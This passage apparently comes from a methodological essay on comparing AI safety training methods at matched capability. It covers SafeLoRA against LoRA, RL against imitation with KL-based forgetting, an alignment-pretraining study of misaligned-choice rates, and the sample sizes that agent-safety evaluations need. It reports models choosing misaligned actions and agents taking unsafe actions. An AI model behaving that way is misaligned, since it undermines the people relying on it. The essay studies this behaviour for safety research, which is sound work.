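| Yes/no reading questions | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.4 / 7.1 | 90.7 / 10.0 |

On school maths, the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint had barely improved on the 45.9% the model scored before any fine-tuning. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is a much better match for LoRA because it scored less than a point lower, and it still produced under half as many harmful answers as LoRA. Matching on capability therefore strengthens the case for SafeLoRA on this task.

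On science questions, SafeLoRA looks slightly safer than LoRA with one checkpoint and less safe with the other, but neither checkpoint is a close match because both are at least 4 points less accurate than LoRA. On reading questions, all three accuracies are within half a point of one another, yet one SafeLoRA checkpoint gives 0.7 points fewer harmful answers than LoRA and the other gives 2.2 points more. The two SafeLoRA checkpoints thus differ more from each other than either does from LoRA. A researcher should therefore compare several checkpoints per method within the tolerance.

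The selection rule is also uneven because it uses the safety results to choose one of the SafeLoRA checkpoints but none of the LoRA checkpoints. A fairer rule would set an accuracy target, choose each method's least harmful checkpoint among those that meet it, and retest both on new prompts, because the lowest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Matching on training time would give a different result. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. Fine-tuning looks damaging to safety after one epoch, but by the last epoch, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning.

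Task accuracy can also miss a loss of general ability. Some models trained on ARC, a science test with single-letter answers, began to answer safety prompts with a single letter. The automated judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe, though a single letter is harmless. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ARC, the most accurate LoRA checkpoint scored 86.9% on the task, and Llama Guard marked 48.7% of its safety answers as unsafe. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 85.9%, with 5.8% marked as unsafe. Much of this 43-point safety advantage at similar accuracy probably comes from the judge's mistakes.

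This error makes an incapable model look dangerous, whereas the benchmarks that count failed attacks as safe make such a model look harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting *perplexity* alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, so a high value suggests the answers may be incoherent. Readers should also check which safety test a study used, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after training on school maths, was less harmful than the original on one set of prompts and more harmful on another.

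### RL and imitation at equal accuracy on a new task

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) directly compared RL with imitation. It measured forgetting, the loss of older abilities while a model learns a new task, but its design would suit a safety study. In each comparison, both methods started from the same model and used the same prompts. A 3-billion-parameter language model learned maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model learned to pick up a can. The RL reward depended only on success or failure, with no extra term to keep the model close to its starting point.

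Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on unrelated tests, and drew a curve through the best trade-offs. This compares the methods at many levels of capability instead of one, and the varied settings help the two methods' capability levels overlap. It also reduces the risk that one method looks worse because its settings were poor. Because the same team trained both sets of models from the same starting model, there are few hidden causes that could explain a difference between the methods.

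At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten less. Their older abilities hardly changed, while those of the imitation models declined, most sharply in maths. Matching on compute would be less informative. RL has to generate its own attempts, so with the same compute it would probably reach a lower accuracy, and the comparison would mix differences in learning with differences in forgetting.

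Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far each method moves a model from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task:

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) × ln(*p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*)),

where *p*₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, *p*(*y*) is the trained model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. In a small test case, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "6" with 0.3 and an odd digit with 0.1. One trained network changes these to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. Another learns to answer "6" almost always, giving 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both are right 99% of the time, but the first has moved by 0.14 and the second by 2.33.

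KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the test case, where RL and imitation fell on the same curve, and 71% in the language models. Matching on KL divergence instead of accuracy would therefore remove most of RL's advantage. That match explains why ordinary RL forgets less, but a developer choosing between the two methods would still want to match on accuracy. In the test case, imitation beat RL when its labels were the correct ones closest to the original network's answers. So the advantage comes from which answers the model learns, and RL usually leads it to answers closer to the original model's.

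A composite capability index would be a bad matching variable here. Forgetting is a loss of general capability, so matching models on the index would remove most of the difference in forgetting the comparison is meant to measure.

If a researcher measured unsafe actions instead of forgetting, models matched on new-task accuracy would still differ in general capability, because the RL model would retain more of its other abilities. If unsafe actions increase with general capability, RL would then look less safe than it should. Safety training methods can also differ in how much general capability they preserve. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety training by imitation frequently lowers reasoning models' scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME, so some of the apparent gain in safety could come from having made the model weaker.

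### Equal compute first, capability afterwards

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the training recipe and checked capability at the end. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed in its coverage of AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text without most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

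The compute match is very close. By the 6*NT* rule, training on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the synthetic documents add 1%. On the P ladder, 1% more compute would change unsafe actions by less than 0.01 per 100 tasks, so the comparison estimates the total effect of changing the text.

The study measured how often a model, asked to act as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned option from two actions in a short scenario. Some scenarios had matching synthetic documents, and others were new.

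| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so poor understanding of the questions could partly explain the 45% and 51%, but not the 9% and 6%.

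Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training and tested the main versions on seven capability benchmarks. The model trained on documents about good behaviour averaged 0.45, and the ordinary model averaged 0.49. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the first model made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The 4-point benchmark gap could explain the whole 25-point difference only if each benchmark point added about 6 points of misalignment.

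Another version makes such a steep slope look unlikely. It received the documents on good behaviour only in the last 1% of base-model training, averaged 0.47 on the benchmarks and chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. The model that had them throughout chose it 13.2% of the time in the same test, so regaining half the lost capability came with only 2 percentage points more misalignment. This is rough evidence, because the late version also saw about a tenth as much synthetic text. A more direct check would be to give the same further training to an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary model that also scores 0.45, then compare it with the model that had the documents throughout.

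Matching these four models on task horizon would do little. They lack the tool use and long-context reasoning that agent tasks need, so all four would probably have horizons close to zero and count as matched. It is still unknown whether the documents would make a capable agent safer during hours of unattended work.

### What a match on task horizon or paid work would need

None of these five studies matches on task horizon or paid work. Four use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are cheap enough to train many times but too weak for long jobs. A study of long unattended work would need stronger models trained with each approach, preferably by one developer from the same starting model, with several checkpoints whose task horizons fall between, say, one and four hours.

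It would also need far more tasks than the existing suites contain. If unsafe actions occur at R2's and P3's rates of 3.5 and 4.0 per 100 tasks, one run through METR's 228 tasks gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 on the difference, which is seven times the difference. The margin for the Remote Labor Index, which has 240 projects, would be only slightly smaller. Reducing it to 0.5 would take 11,500 tasks per system, or 48 runs of every project. At the limit of $50 per run that the Center for AI Safety set for most models, that could cost up to $575,000 per system. The number of runs needed is actually higher, because repeated runs of one project aren't independent.

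The comparison would need fewer tasks if each gave agents more opportunities to misbehave. If the misbehavior rates were 35% and 40%, about 720 tasks per system would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, the difference between the rates. The researcher would have to measure capability on separate tasks to avoid criterion contamination, and the higher rates wouldn't apply to ordinary work.

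Producing the imitation-heavy systems may be the hardest part. Few people have recorded every step of a job lasting several hours, so the obvious source of examples is an RL-trained agent's own successful runs. But when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model by imitation on an RL-trained model's answers, it showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL. An agent trained on another agent's runs might likewise pick up that agent's unsafe habits, and the two approaches would then look equally safe because one agent had copied the other. To avoid this, the study would have to pay skilled people to record themselves doing the work.
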